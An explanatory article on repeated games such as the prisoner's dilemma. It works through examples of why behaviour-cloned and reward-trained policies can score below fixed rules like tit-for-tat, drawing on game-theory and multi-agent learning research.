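# Why cloned and trained agents can score below simple fixed strategies in repeated games

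## Repeated games, fixed strategies and learned policies

A repeated game is a small game that the same players play many times, each seeing what the other did in earlier rounds. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use these games to study how cooperation starts and breaks down, since players who remember earlier rounds can reward and retaliate. Some programs that play them follow a fixed strategy, a rule that someone wrote in advance and that training never changes. Others follow a policy that a computer learned, either from records of earlier play or from the scores the policy earned during training. A learned policy often does at least as well as a one-line rule against the opponents it learned from, but against different opponents it can earn less than that rule, and occasionally less than random moves.

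In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) trained a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of how well each move has scored in each situation. It practised against another program of the same kind, with a memory of one round. They then tested it against 43 programs from competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s, in matches of 1,000 rounds where a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. It lost about 531 points a match, whereas uniform random play averages zero against any opponent. During practice, the two learners' scores had always summed to zero, so the pair had broken even overall.

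Trained policies can also outscore simple fixed strategies. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained policies against more than 170 opponents, and the trained policies took the top eleven places in a tournament of 176 strategies. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, did not win once in 50,000 runs of that tournament. How well a trained policy scores depends a good deal on which opponents it learned with, which ones it meets later, and what the learning method could observe.

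### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, which two scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, invented around 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. The usual payoffs are these, with the player's own points first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
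| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores more than cooperating in any single round, whatever the opponent does. It earns 5 points rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, which is less than the 3 each they would get by both cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, because each player would average only (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 points a round.

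Repetition alone does not fix this. If both players know that the match has 200 rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 200, because the other has no later round in which to respond. Since both will defect in round 200 whatever happens in round 199, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 199 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod argues that cooperation requires an indefinite number of rounds. The players must be likely enough to meet again, and care enough about that next meeting, that defecting would leave them worse off.

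The payoffs determine how large the chance of another round has to be. Suppose the match continues with probability w after every round, and the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − w) points on average. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which averages 5 + w/(1 − w) over the match. Cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least one half. At w = 0.99, an average match lasts 100 rounds, and cooperating earns 300 points on average while defecting earns 104.

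All of this depends on how the opponent reacts. If the opponent chooses moves without regard to earlier rounds, a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the single game played over and over, and the best strategy is to defect every time.

### What a strategy is

A strategy maps the history of a match to a move, or to a probability for each move. Each round has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds allow 4¹⁰ histories, more than a million. Writing out a reply to each is impractical, so practical strategies use a summary of the history. Lanctot and colleagues similarly define a policy as a map from an observation to probabilities over actions, and use "recall" for the number of past rounds in the observation.

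A strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that remembers only the previous round needs a move for five situations: the opening round and each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These five moves are enough to define the basic strategies. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect, and each pair in the top row gives the player's own last move and then the opponent's.

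| Strategy | Opening | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Uniform random | C or D, evenly | same | same | same | same |

Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. Its move can depend only on the last round, with cooperation if both players cooperated and defection otherwise, because mutual cooperation cannot recur after its own first defection unless an error flips a move. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a win (3 or 5 points) and switches after a loss (0 or 1).

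Tit-for-tat is a one-line rule. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs from that tournament running again. In the tit-for-tat entry, one line sets the program's next move equal to the opponent's previous move. The entry needs no separate rule for its first move, because the tournament code supplies "cooperate" as the opponent's imaginary move before the first round.

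Six rounds are enough to distinguish the four simplest reactive and unreactive rules. The opponent is first a script that plays C, D, C, C, D, C whatever happens, and then tit-for-tat.

| Strategy | Moves against the script | Points against the script | Points against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C | 12 | 18 |
| Always defect | D D D D D D | 22 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C D | 16 | 18 |
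| Grim trigger | C C D D D D | 19 | 18 |

The ranking reverses when the opponent changes. A learner trained only against the script would, if it learned perfectly, defect every round and score 22 points, six more than tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, the same policy scores 10, while tit-for-tat would score 18 and random play would average 15.25. The learner plays correctly against its training opponent, but it had no chance to learn that another opponent might retaliate.

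### Two ways of learning, and what each one sees

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict a demonstrator's next move. Each training example pairs a history h from a recorded match with the move a that the demonstrator made next. Training makes the recorded moves as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log π(a | h) over all examples, where π(a | h) is the probability that the policy gives to move a after history h. The sum does not include points, so a wrong prediction that would lose a whole match counts no more than one that would not affect the score.

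*Learning to Beat ByteRL* (2024) cloned ByteRL, an agent for a collectible card game, using more than 125,000 matches between two copies of the agent. These matches produced roughly 3.5 million pairs of a situation and a move, about 28 per match. Match results were used only at the end, to pick the best of several saved versions of the clone. Although the dataset is large, it only shows ByteRL playing against itself, so the clone must extrapolate how the agent would respond to a weaker or more unusual opponent.

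In the prisoner's dilemma, a record of a million rounds between two tit-for-tat players shows both cooperating in every round. Three other strategies fit that record perfectly: always cooperate, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. A clone trained only on this record cannot learn which of the four to copy, because they behave differently only after someone defects.

Training by reward instead adjusts a policy according to its score. Harper and colleagues mostly used evolutionary search. By default, the procedure maintains a group of 40 candidate policies, plays each many times against the training opponents, keeps the ten best, refills the group with altered and recombined versions of these, and repeats this for 500 generations. The consequences of a policy's own moves therefore affect whether it survives. If it defects against grim trigger, its score falls, and variants that defect less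 will replace it. But during training it never meets opponents outside the training pool, which is the set of opponents used in training together with how often it meets each.

That pool can consist of fixed opponents, as in the work of Harper and colleagues, so that the learner faces the same strategies throughout training. A learner can also practise against a copy of itself, as the Q-learning program with the 531-point loss did. No one has to write any opponents for this, and the opponent improves along with the learner. But two learners of the same kind may never produce the behaviour that other programs show, and then neither learns to deal with it.

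Lanctot and colleagues combined the two in a training method called PopRL, which picks the opponent for each match at random from a mixed pool. With some set probability the opponent is another learner of the same kind, and otherwise it is one of the 43 programs, each equally likely. This is meant to let the learner find weaknesses in the programs while also facing an opponent that can find weaknesses in it.

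### The baseline gap

To say that a policy "falls below" a simple rule, one has to run both against the same opponents. The baseline gap is the difference between the two averages:

gap(π, b) = Σ q(o) × [S(π, o) − S(b, o)]

Here π is the policy, b is the named fixed strategy used as the baseline, and the sum runs over all the opponents o in the test. S(π, o) and S(b, o) are the mean scores of the policy and the baseline against opponent o, and q(o) is that opponent's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A negative gap means the policy earned less than the baseline would have. With random play as the baseline, the rock-paper-scissors learner had a gap of about −531 points a match, a shortfall of a little over half a point a round.

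That definition requires tit-for-tat to play the matches itself, at the same length and under the same rules. Its score can't be worked out from the opponent's recorded moves in a finished match, because an opponent that reacts would have moved differently against tit-for-tat. When either side uses chance, a single match is weak evidence, which is why Harper and colleagues ran their tournament 50,000 times.

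Whether a learned policy scores above or below a baseline can depend on how the test opponents are weighted. In the six-round matches above, the policy that always defects scores 6 points more than tit-for-tat when the opponent is the script, and 8 points fewer when the opponent is tit-for-tat. If a share s of the test opponents are scripts and the rest play tit-for-tat, the average gap is 6s − 8(1 − s), which is zero when s is 4/7. The same policy therefore scores higher than tit-for-tat with 60 per cent scripts and lower with 50 per cent, so any claim that a policy beats or loses to a baseline is only as good as the choice of opponents.

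### Winning, outscoring tit-for-tat, and scoring as much as possible

"Success" in a repeated game can mean that the policy beat its opponent, that it scored more than tit-for-tat would have, or that it scored as much as it could have, and reports often conflate the three.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a policy can win nearly every match, meaning it finishes with more points than its opponent, and still score poorly overall. Tit-for-tat never wins a match, because it defects only after its opponent has. Axelrod observes that it does well by drawing cooperation out of others. In the tournament that Harper and colleagues ran, always defect won on average about 162 of its 175 matches but did not rank near the top on points. The highest scorer, a trained policy based on a lookup table, averaged 2.955 points a round and won only about 48 matches. None of the leading scorers was among the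 fifteen strategies with the most wins. The distinction between winning and scoring well matters less in rock-paper-scissors, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

The baseline gap measures whether a policy scored more than tit-for-tat would have. It does not depend on the opponent's total, so a policy can lose every match and still have a positive gap.

The tit-for-tat baseline often understates how much a policy could have scored, because tit-for-tat is often not the best response, the policy that earns the most against a given opponent. Against uniform random play, tit-for-tat averages 2.25 points a round and always defect averages 3. Against always cooperate, tit-for-tat averages 3 and always defect averages 5. In the six-round match against tit-for-tat, always defect beats its opponent by 10 points to 5 but scores 8 fewer than the tit-for-tat baseline. A player who knows the length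 of the match can score 20 by cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last.

When there are several possible opponents, averaging the scores of the best responses to each one gives a ceiling that may be out of reach. Suppose that half the opponents always cooperate and half play grim trigger, in long matches, with no labels to tell them apart. The separate best responses average (5 + 3)/2 = 4 points a round. But the two kinds of opponent behave identically until someone defects against them, and a single defection makes grim trigger defect for the rest of the match. No policy can do much better than 3. Scoring below the ceiling is therefore weak evidence of bad training, but scoring below tit-for-tat is stronger evidence, because a rule that needs no training earned the higher score.

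Tit-for-tat is a good yardstick because it is short and public, and because it can never finish a match more than five points behind its opponent, but that doesn't make it optimal. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) reports that it was considered the most robust basic strategy after Axelrod's tournaments, and that trained strategies later took the top ranks. Knight and colleagues conclude that Axelrod's field was especially favourable to it, and they list win-stay lose-shift and more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat among the strategies that can outperform it. The top-ranked trained strategies have no better claim to be optimal in general. Harper and colleagues say the best settings for theirs will depend on the pool of opponents.

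## What fixed rules guarantee and what best responses give up

A fixed strategy never changes, so we can sometimes prove how it will do against every possible opponent. Tit-for-tat has two guarantees of this kind, and proving them takes only counting. Training by reward comes with no such proof, and the best policy for a training pool may lack a guarantee that tit-for-tat has.

### Two floors for tit-for-tat

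Tit-for-tat never finishes a match more than 5 points behind its opponent. Players score the same in a round unless only one of them defects, in which case the defector scores 5 points more. The gap between their totals is 5 points times the difference in their number of defections. Tit-for-tat answers each defection by defecting in the next round, so only a defection in the last round goes unanswered. It finishes 5 points behind if the opponent defected in the last round, and level if not. This holds for any opponent, including one that knows it is facing tit-for-tat.

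A small deficit would be little comfort if both players could end up with almost nothing, but tit-for-tat also has a minimum score. Over n rounds, it never earns less than n − 1 points. It scores 0 only when it cooperates and the opponent defects. Suppose this happens k times. After each of these rounds, tit-for-tat defects until the opponent cooperates again, and it scores 5 in the round when the opponent does so. Any two zero-point rounds therefore have at least one 5-point round between them, and every other round pays at least 1. When k is at least 1, the total is at least

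5(k − 1) + (n − 2k + 1) = n + 3k − 4

which is smallest at k = 1, where it equals n − 1. When k is 0, the opponent never defected, and tit-for-tat scored 3n. In 200 rounds the floor is 199 points. Always defect holds tit-for-tat to exactly that, with 0 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199.

Always defect guarantees at least n points because a defector scores at least 1 in every round. A strategy that opens by cooperating can guarantee at most n − 1, since it may be facing always defect. Tit-for-tat therefore gives up one guaranteed point for the chance of mutual cooperation, which can yield up to 2 extra points in every round.

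Tit-for-tat also earns 3 points in every round against any opponent that never defects first, as does every other strategy that never defects first. Over 200 rounds, it earns 600 points against always cooperate, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift or another tit-for-tat. This score depends on the opponent, so it is not a floor, but a learned policy can lose far more points by giving it up than by giving up the floor.

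### Where copying is unbeatable

The five-point limit is related to a more general result about imitation. In *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, Ueda (2025) calls a strategy unbeatable if its average payoff per round over an endless match is never lower than its opponent's. A five-point difference has no effect on that average, so tit-for-tat counts as unbeatable even though it never wins a match.

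The original conditions come from Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, whose results Ueda summarises. In repeated two-player games where both players have the same options and payoffs, tit-for-tat is unbeatable exactly when the game is a potential game. This means each outcome can be assigned a number so that whenever one player alone changes move, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as the number. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game because we can assign 0 to mutual cooperation, 2 to either outcome with a single defector, and 3 to mutual defection. Switching to defection raises a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator (from 3 to 5) and by 1 against a defector (from 0 to 1), and the assigned numbers rise by the same amounts.

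Tit-for-tat's guarantee depends on the game as well as the rule, and it does not hold in rock-paper-scissors. If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in rotation, a player that copies the opponent's previous move loses every round after the first, because each move in the rotation beats the one before it. Over 1,000 rounds the copier would lose about 999 points.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper also studied a rule called imitate-if-better, which copies the opponent's last move only after scoring less than the opponent. It is unbeatable exactly when the game contains no cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma, imitate-if-better is grim trigger. A player who cooperates against a defector copies the defection in the next round, then keeps defecting because a defector never scores less than its opponent in any round.

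Ueda's own results concern two groups playing the same game side by side, where a player in one group copies the player with the same role in the other. In Ueda's example, Alice decides how much apple juice a firm produces by copying Bob, who makes the same decision for orange juice. Plain copying guarantees that Alice does at least as well as Bob only if each action's payoff doesn't depend on what the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating scores 3 or 0 depending on the opponent, so the guarantee doesn't hold. If Alice copies a cooperating Bob, and her opponent defects while his cooperates, she scores 0 in every round and he scores 3.

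Tit-for-tat is safe because it copies its current opponent, so each defection comes back to the player who made it. Behaviour cloning also imitates, but it copies a player recorded in another match, so imitation alone does not give a cloned policy tit-for-tat's guarantee.

### What the floors leave out

Neither floor implies a high score. The 199 guaranteed points are about a third of what two cooperating players each earn in 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat also never exploits an opponent that would not retaliate, such as always cooperate.

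A mistake can also do lasting damage. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate for ten rounds, and then one defects by accident in round 11. The other copies that defection in round 12, while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then copies the second's defection in round 13, and the two take turns defecting until the match ends or another mistake interrupts them. If there is no other mistake, each earns 30 points in the first ten rounds and an average of 2.5 a round in the remaining 190, for a total of 505 instead of the 600 each would have earned by cooperating throughout.

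The five-point limit assumes that tit-for-tat never makes a mistaken move. If it cooperates by accident when it should have defected, one of the opponent's defections goes unanswered, and tit-for-tat can fall another 5 points behind. Ueda notes that tit-for-tat is more vulnerable to such noise than win-stay lose-shift. When two win-stay lose-shift players are cooperating and one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Noise also affects tournament rankings, but these depend on the whole field of entrants.

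### How training can lose a floor without losing a point

Suppose a learner trains only against tit-for-tat, in matches whose end it can't predict. These matches, like the cloned record of two tit-for-tat players, give it no reason to prefer tit-for-tat to always cooperating, because both strategies earn 3 points a round.

*Tit for Tattling* (2022) makes the same point about populations in which successful strategies spread. Unconditional cooperators do as well among tit-for-tat players as tit-for-tat does, so nothing stops their numbers from growing.

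If the learner drifts to always cooperate, its training score stays the same, but it loses both floors. Against always defect, it would earn 0 points in 200 rounds and finish 1,000 behind, while tit-for-tat would earn 199 and finish 5 behind. To prevent this drift, the training pool must include opponents against which retaliation earns more points.

### A cheap test that can't be undone

A learner can also give up a guarantee because doing so raises its score. Suppose half the training pool always cooperates and the other half plays tit-for-tat, in matches of 200 rounds. A good policy for this pool has to identify its opponent, which it can only do by defecting.

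One policy defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. If the opponent cooperated in round 2, the policy defects for the rest of the match. Otherwise it cooperates in round 3 and copies the opponent's last move from then on. The table gives its points against both training opponents and against grim trigger, which was not used in training.

| Opponent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Each later round | Total | Tit-for-tat's total |
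|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 998 | 600 |
| Tit-for-tat | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 599 | 600 |
| Grim trigger | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 202 | 600 |

The policy averages (998 + 599)/2 = 798.5 points in training, compared with 600 for tit-for-tat, so its baseline gap is +198.5. It is very nearly the best response to this pool, since the highest possible mean is 799.5, which it would reach by defecting against tit-for-tat in the final round. Poor optimisation therefore doesn't explain the result against grim trigger.

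Against grim trigger, the baseline gap is −398, almost all of it because the policy defects in round 1. After that defection, even a player who knew exactly how grim trigger works could finish with at most 204 points, by defecting in every remaining round. The policy finishes 2 points below that because it tries to restore cooperation.

In training, the policy learned that it could defect to test its opponent and then restore cooperation. Defecting once against tit-for-tat loses only one point over the whole match, because tit-for-tat returns to cooperation as soon as its opponent does. Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, but it also responds by defecting in round 2, so the policy can't tell the two apart until round 3. By then it has already lost the cooperation that would have earned it 3 points a round. This is a case of failed exploitation, in which a policy tries to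 take advantage of its opponent and loses points because the opponent punishes the attempt.

One remedy is to add grim trigger to the training pool, which works if grim trigger is common enough. In a match of n rounds, the test scores 2n − 2 points more than tit-for-tat against always cooperate and 2n − 2 fewer against grim trigger. If the pool contains only these two strategies, the test scores higher on average whenever always cooperate is the more common one. But no training pool can remove the conflict between exploiting always cooperate and keeping grim trigger's cooperation.

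In this example, the testing policy keeps both guarantees almost intact. It earns at least 198 points against any opponent and never finishes more than 10 points behind, and both worst cases occur against always defect. But it gives up tit-for-tat's guarantee of 600 points against opponents that never defect first. A designer who checked only the guaranteed minimum and the largest possible deficit would miss this loss.

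### The same opponents in different proportions

As in the six-round matches, a change in how common each opponent is can also push a policy below tit-for-tat. In a mix of unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players, always defect earns 1,000 points from each cooperator and 204 from each tit-for-tat player over 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat earns 600 from both. If s is the share of cooperators, always defect scores higher when

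1,000s + 204(1 − s) > 600

which means that s must exceed 396/796, or about 49.7 per cent. A learner choosing between these two strategies would pick always defect if it trained with 60 per cent cooperators. With 40 per cent it would then average 522.4 points, which is 77.6 below tit-for-tat.

A learner that can respond to its opponent's moves has a better option, the testing policy. In this mix, it outscores tit-for-tat whenever more than one opponent in 399 is an unconditional cooperator, because the test gains 398 points against a cooperator and loses only 1 against tit-for-tat. It therefore still does well after almost any change in the proportions, but it can do badly against a new kind of opponent, because a defection may lose more points there.

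### Which rules learners settle on

In these examples the training opponents stay the same. When two learners train against each other, each one's opponent keeps changing, and their final strategies are harder to predict.

In an early and influential paper, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent remembered only the previous round and learned a probability of cooperating in each situation. Each agent scored −1 a round when both cooperated and −2 when both defected. Independent learners, which treat the opponent as a fixed part of their surroundings, learned to defect in every situation and averaged −1.98 a round over 50 training runs.

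Foerster and colleagues also tested a method in which each agent accounts for how its policy will affect the opponent's next learning step. Pairs of these agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. This shows that cooperative policies were available to the independent learners, but their learning method led them to other policies.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, later examined which strategies two learners could keep using once they had reached them. They checked all sixteen strategies that choose a definite move for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A strategy passes if it is the best response to itself after every one of these outcomes, including those that occur only when a player deviates. The learners value a point in the next round at γ points now, a point two rounds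 from now at γ², and so on, so the discount factor γ plays the same role as w, the chance of another round.

Always defect passes at every value of γ. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves this by showing that cooperating with an opponent that always defects lowers the score for the round and gains nothing later. Usui and Ueda find that grim trigger passes when γ exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation and P is the payoff from mutual defection. With the usual payoffs, this threshold is 2/4, or one half, the same as the threshold for w.

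Win-stay lose-shift needs γ to exceed (T − R)/(R − P), which is 2/2 = 1 with these payoffs. Since γ is always below 1, the strategy never passes. A player who defects once against it gets 5 points and then 1 point before cooperation resumes. Two rounds of cooperation also give 6 points, but the defector gets more of them in the first round, and discounting makes earlier points worth more.

Tit-for-tat fails too, except when the payoffs and γ meet an exact equality that the usual payoffs do not meet. It fails because, after one player defects by mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round. Either could earn 3 a round in the long run by cooperating after the other's defection. When γ is above 2/3, the best response to tit-for-tat is always cooperate, so an agent that learns against tit-for-tat has no incentive to retaliate. Two tit-for-tat players can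 still be in equilibrium in the weaker sense that neither gains by changing strategy at the start of a match. Usui and Ueda's test is stricter because learners that explore sometimes reach situations that normal play avoids.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, reached matching conclusions for the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c points and the other player gains b. They proved that a pair of strategies is stable under learning, meaning that small disturbances die away, if every move it prescribes is strictly better than the alternative. When agents rarely explore, always defect is stable for every γ, grim trigger is stable when γ exceeds c/b, and win-stay lose-shift is stable when γ exceeds c/(b − c). Usui and Ueda's general formulas give the same two thresholds for the donation game's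 payoffs.

Tit-for-tat is never stable in this game. Against tit-for-tat, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is the same after all four outcomes of the previous round. A learner should therefore always cooperate or always defect, whereas tit-for-tat cooperates after some outcomes and defects after others.

Exploration narrows the range of γ in which grim trigger is stable. With b = 5, c = 1 and one move in ten chosen at random, Geng and colleagues' formulas make grim trigger stable only for γ between about 0.23 and 0.89. The upper limit exists because an opponent stuck in defection occasionally cooperates at random, and if the player cooperates in the same round, both return to cooperation. A player who cares enough about the future should therefore keep trying to cooperate, but grim trigger keeps defecting. The same test with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives a range of about 0.57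 to 0.97, so two grim triggers would be unstable at γ = 0.99.

Stability under learning and safety against outsiders are different properties. The table compares them for the usual payoffs and 200-round matches. The last column is for agents that rarely explore.

| Strategy | Lowest possible score | Largest possible deficit | Score against grim trigger | Stable between two learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
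| Always defect | 200 | 0 | 204 | Yes |
| Grim trigger | 199 | 5 | 600 | If γ is above 0.5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 100 | 500 | 600 | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 199 | 5 | 600 | No |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | No |

In donation games where the benefit is large enough, learners can settle on win-stay lose-shift and cooperate reliably with each other. But against an opponent that always defects, win-stay lose-shift cooperates every second round, so it loses both of tit-for-tat's guaranteed minimums.

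Learners will not necessarily settle on a strategy that passes a stability test. In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, Geng and colleagues started Q-learning agents at always defect and gradually reduced their exploration. Over 100 runs the agents moved from always defect to win-stay lose-shift, even though always defect is stable. Each update used a batch of only 64 interactions, and the random variation between batches was enough to push agents out of mutual defection.

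Some cooperation among learners comes from too little exploration. Geng and colleagues found that Q-learners can keep cooperating even in a one-shot donation game, where defection is always better, if they start with high enough estimates and rarely explore. An agent that rarely tries the move it thinks is worse is slow to correct its estimate of that move. With b = 2 and c = 1, this false equilibrium disappears once agents choose more than about 29 per cent of their moves at random. Cooperation in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the agents have learned to reward and punish each other.

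Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, avoid one version of this problem by keeping exploration constant. They are motivated by pricing software, which has to keep experimenting as markets change. Because exploration never fades, a pair of learners does not settle for good on any of the 256 possible pairs of strategies, so Meylahn and Schäfer predict how much time the learners spend cooperating. They compare how far apart the values of the two moves are under win-stay lose-shift and under always defect, since random variation reverses a small difference more easily than a large one. Cooperative strategies can dominate over time, and the prediction matched simulations well, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect.

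How such a learner behaves once deployed therefore depends on when its training stops. The same run may produce one copy saved during a period of cooperation and another saved during a period of mutual defection, and the two would score very differently against tit-for-tat.

The strategy a learning population settles on also depends on how much its members' learning rates vary. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents that all played one another. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and another of cooperating after the other player defected. It repeatedly adjusted both in the direction that raised its own average score fastest. Cooperating took half as many points from an agent as it gave the other player. When all agents learned at the same rate, the population ended up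 always defecting. When their learning rates varied widely, it ended up playing generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation, apart from rare errors, and forgives about half of all defections.

In both cases the agents first stopped forgiving defections. Slow learners then made cooperation profitable again, because they were still returning cooperation after the others had become unforgiving. Wolfe and Plotkin's equations also explain why the population moved beyond plain tit-for-tat. An agent gains by cooperating more whenever its opponents' willingness to cooperate depends strongly enough on how it treats them. Tit-for-tat players' willingness depends on this completely, so an agent among them gains by forgiving, and forgiveness grows until more of it brings no further gain. The resulting strategy scores very well among agents that also use it, but against always defect it would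 keep losing points by cooperating in about half of all rounds.

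## Why cloned policies fail outside their demonstrations

Behaviour cloning ignores points and trains an agent only on what the recordings contain. A clone can predict every recorded move correctly and still play badly once an opponent creates a situation that isn't in the recordings.

### Perfect copies of the wrong rule

A clone trained only on tit-for-tat players meeting each other may learn to always cooperate, as in the earlier example. It then gives every recorded move probability 1, so the sum of log π(a | h) is zero, its highest possible value. Adding more matches of the same kind leaves the sum at zero.

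Over 200 rounds against tit-for-tat, this clone earns 600 points, the same as tit-for-tat itself would. Against always defect, it earns 0, while tit-for-tat earns 199 and uniform random play averages 100.

Another clone might act differently in situations missing from the recordings. In the simplest form of cloning, the policy is a table of how often the demonstrator chose each move in each situation. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, have such a clone choose at random wherever the table is empty. Trained on the same recordings, it would cooperate once against always defect and then play at random, averaging 99.5 points. What a neural network does in an unrecorded situation depends on its design and its starting values, because the data don't determine it.

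Now suppose that half the recordings show pairs of players that always defect. These players defect after mutual defection, which rules out "always cooperate". But the two players' previous moves always match in the recordings, so "copy my own last move" fits as well as "copy the opponent's last move". Two other rules that look back one round fit equally well. The recordings contain both opening moves, so a clone may open with either.

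| Rule that fits the recordings | Points against always defect, opening with C | Points against tit-for-tat, opening with D |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the opponent's last move | 199 | 500 |
| Copy my own last move | 0 | 204 |
| Cooperate only if both cooperated | 199 | 204 |
| Cooperate unless both defected | 0 | 599 |

A few rounds against a different opponent would settle the question. Against an opponent that plays the fixed sequence C, D, C, C, D, C, tit-for-tat defects in round 3, after only the opponent defected in round 2, and cooperates in round 4, after only tit-for-tat defected in round 3. The earlier recordings contain neither reply, even over a million rounds.

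### Extra information can make a clone worse

Cloned policies often fail by copying their own last move, and not only in games. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example from driving. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but only one can see the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. That network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving well, but on the road it doesn't brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

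De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input in several standard control tasks and Atari games. The clones predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly with or without it. When they had to act, the clones given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the clone given the previous action had the lower prediction error but also the lower score.

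Wang and colleagues found that a network with access to the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one without it. But when driving, the network with past positions covered about 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other, and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. So a low prediction error on recordings from the same source is poor evidence of good play, even if those recordings were kept out of training. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this failure the copycat problem when it involves previous actions.

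Hiding a player's own last move from the clone would solve the problem for tit-for-tat, which never uses that move, but would make win-stay lose-shift impossible to copy, because that strategy depends on it. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network to act on any subset of the inputs. They then look for the right subset either by querying the demonstrator or by running the network with different subsets and comparing the rewards.

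In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the second method works only with a suitable opponent. After a cooperative opening, a policy that repeats its own last move and one that copies the opponent's last move both earn 600 points against tit-for-tat. Against an opponent that always defects, the first earns 0 and the second earns 199, so a single match is enough to distinguish them.

### Mixed demonstrators and hidden knowledge

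Many datasets mix the play of several demonstrators. If the clone can't tell them apart, it learns how often they chose each move on average, and it can play worse than they do by following those averages.

Suppose a clone sees only the previous round and is trained on 200-round matches against always defect, half played by tit-for-tat and half by always cooperate. In each of its matches, always cooperate plays 199 rounds in which it has just cooperated and its opponent has just defected. Tit-for-tat is in that situation only once per match, because it defects from the second round on. In the pooled data, the players therefore cooperate in that situation 199 times out of 200.

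The clone learns to cooperate with probability 0.995 in each round until it first defects, after which it always defects. It averages about 73 points, while the average across the two demonstrators is 99.5. The demonstrator with the better response to defection gets out of it quickly, so it provides few examples of how to do so.

A clone whose input includes the whole match so far avoids this loss. It chooses randomly in round 2 and then follows whichever demonstrator would have made that choice, so it averages 99.5. In effect, it uses its own move as evidence about which demonstrator it is copying. This is harmless here, but it can do harm when the demonstrators had information that the clone lacks.

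Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without this knowledge, picks each box half the time:

P(a) = Σ P(a | θ) P(θ)

Here a is the choice of box and θ is the hidden location of the prize. Once the model has picked a box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is still one half. It does this because the expert's choice always revealed the location in the data. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

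The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a demonstrator knows its opponents in advance. It always defects against unconditional cooperators, who make up a quarter of the pool, and always cooperates with tit-for-tat players, who make up the rest. It averages 700 points per 200-round match. Its moves never change within a match, so a clone without the advance knowledge can fit the data by defecting first in a quarter of its matches and then repeating its opening move. If it opens with defection against tit-for-tat, it keeps defecting and earns 204 points. Over the whole pool, the clone averages about 551 points, 49 below tit-for-tat, even though the demonstrator scored 100 above tit-for-tat.

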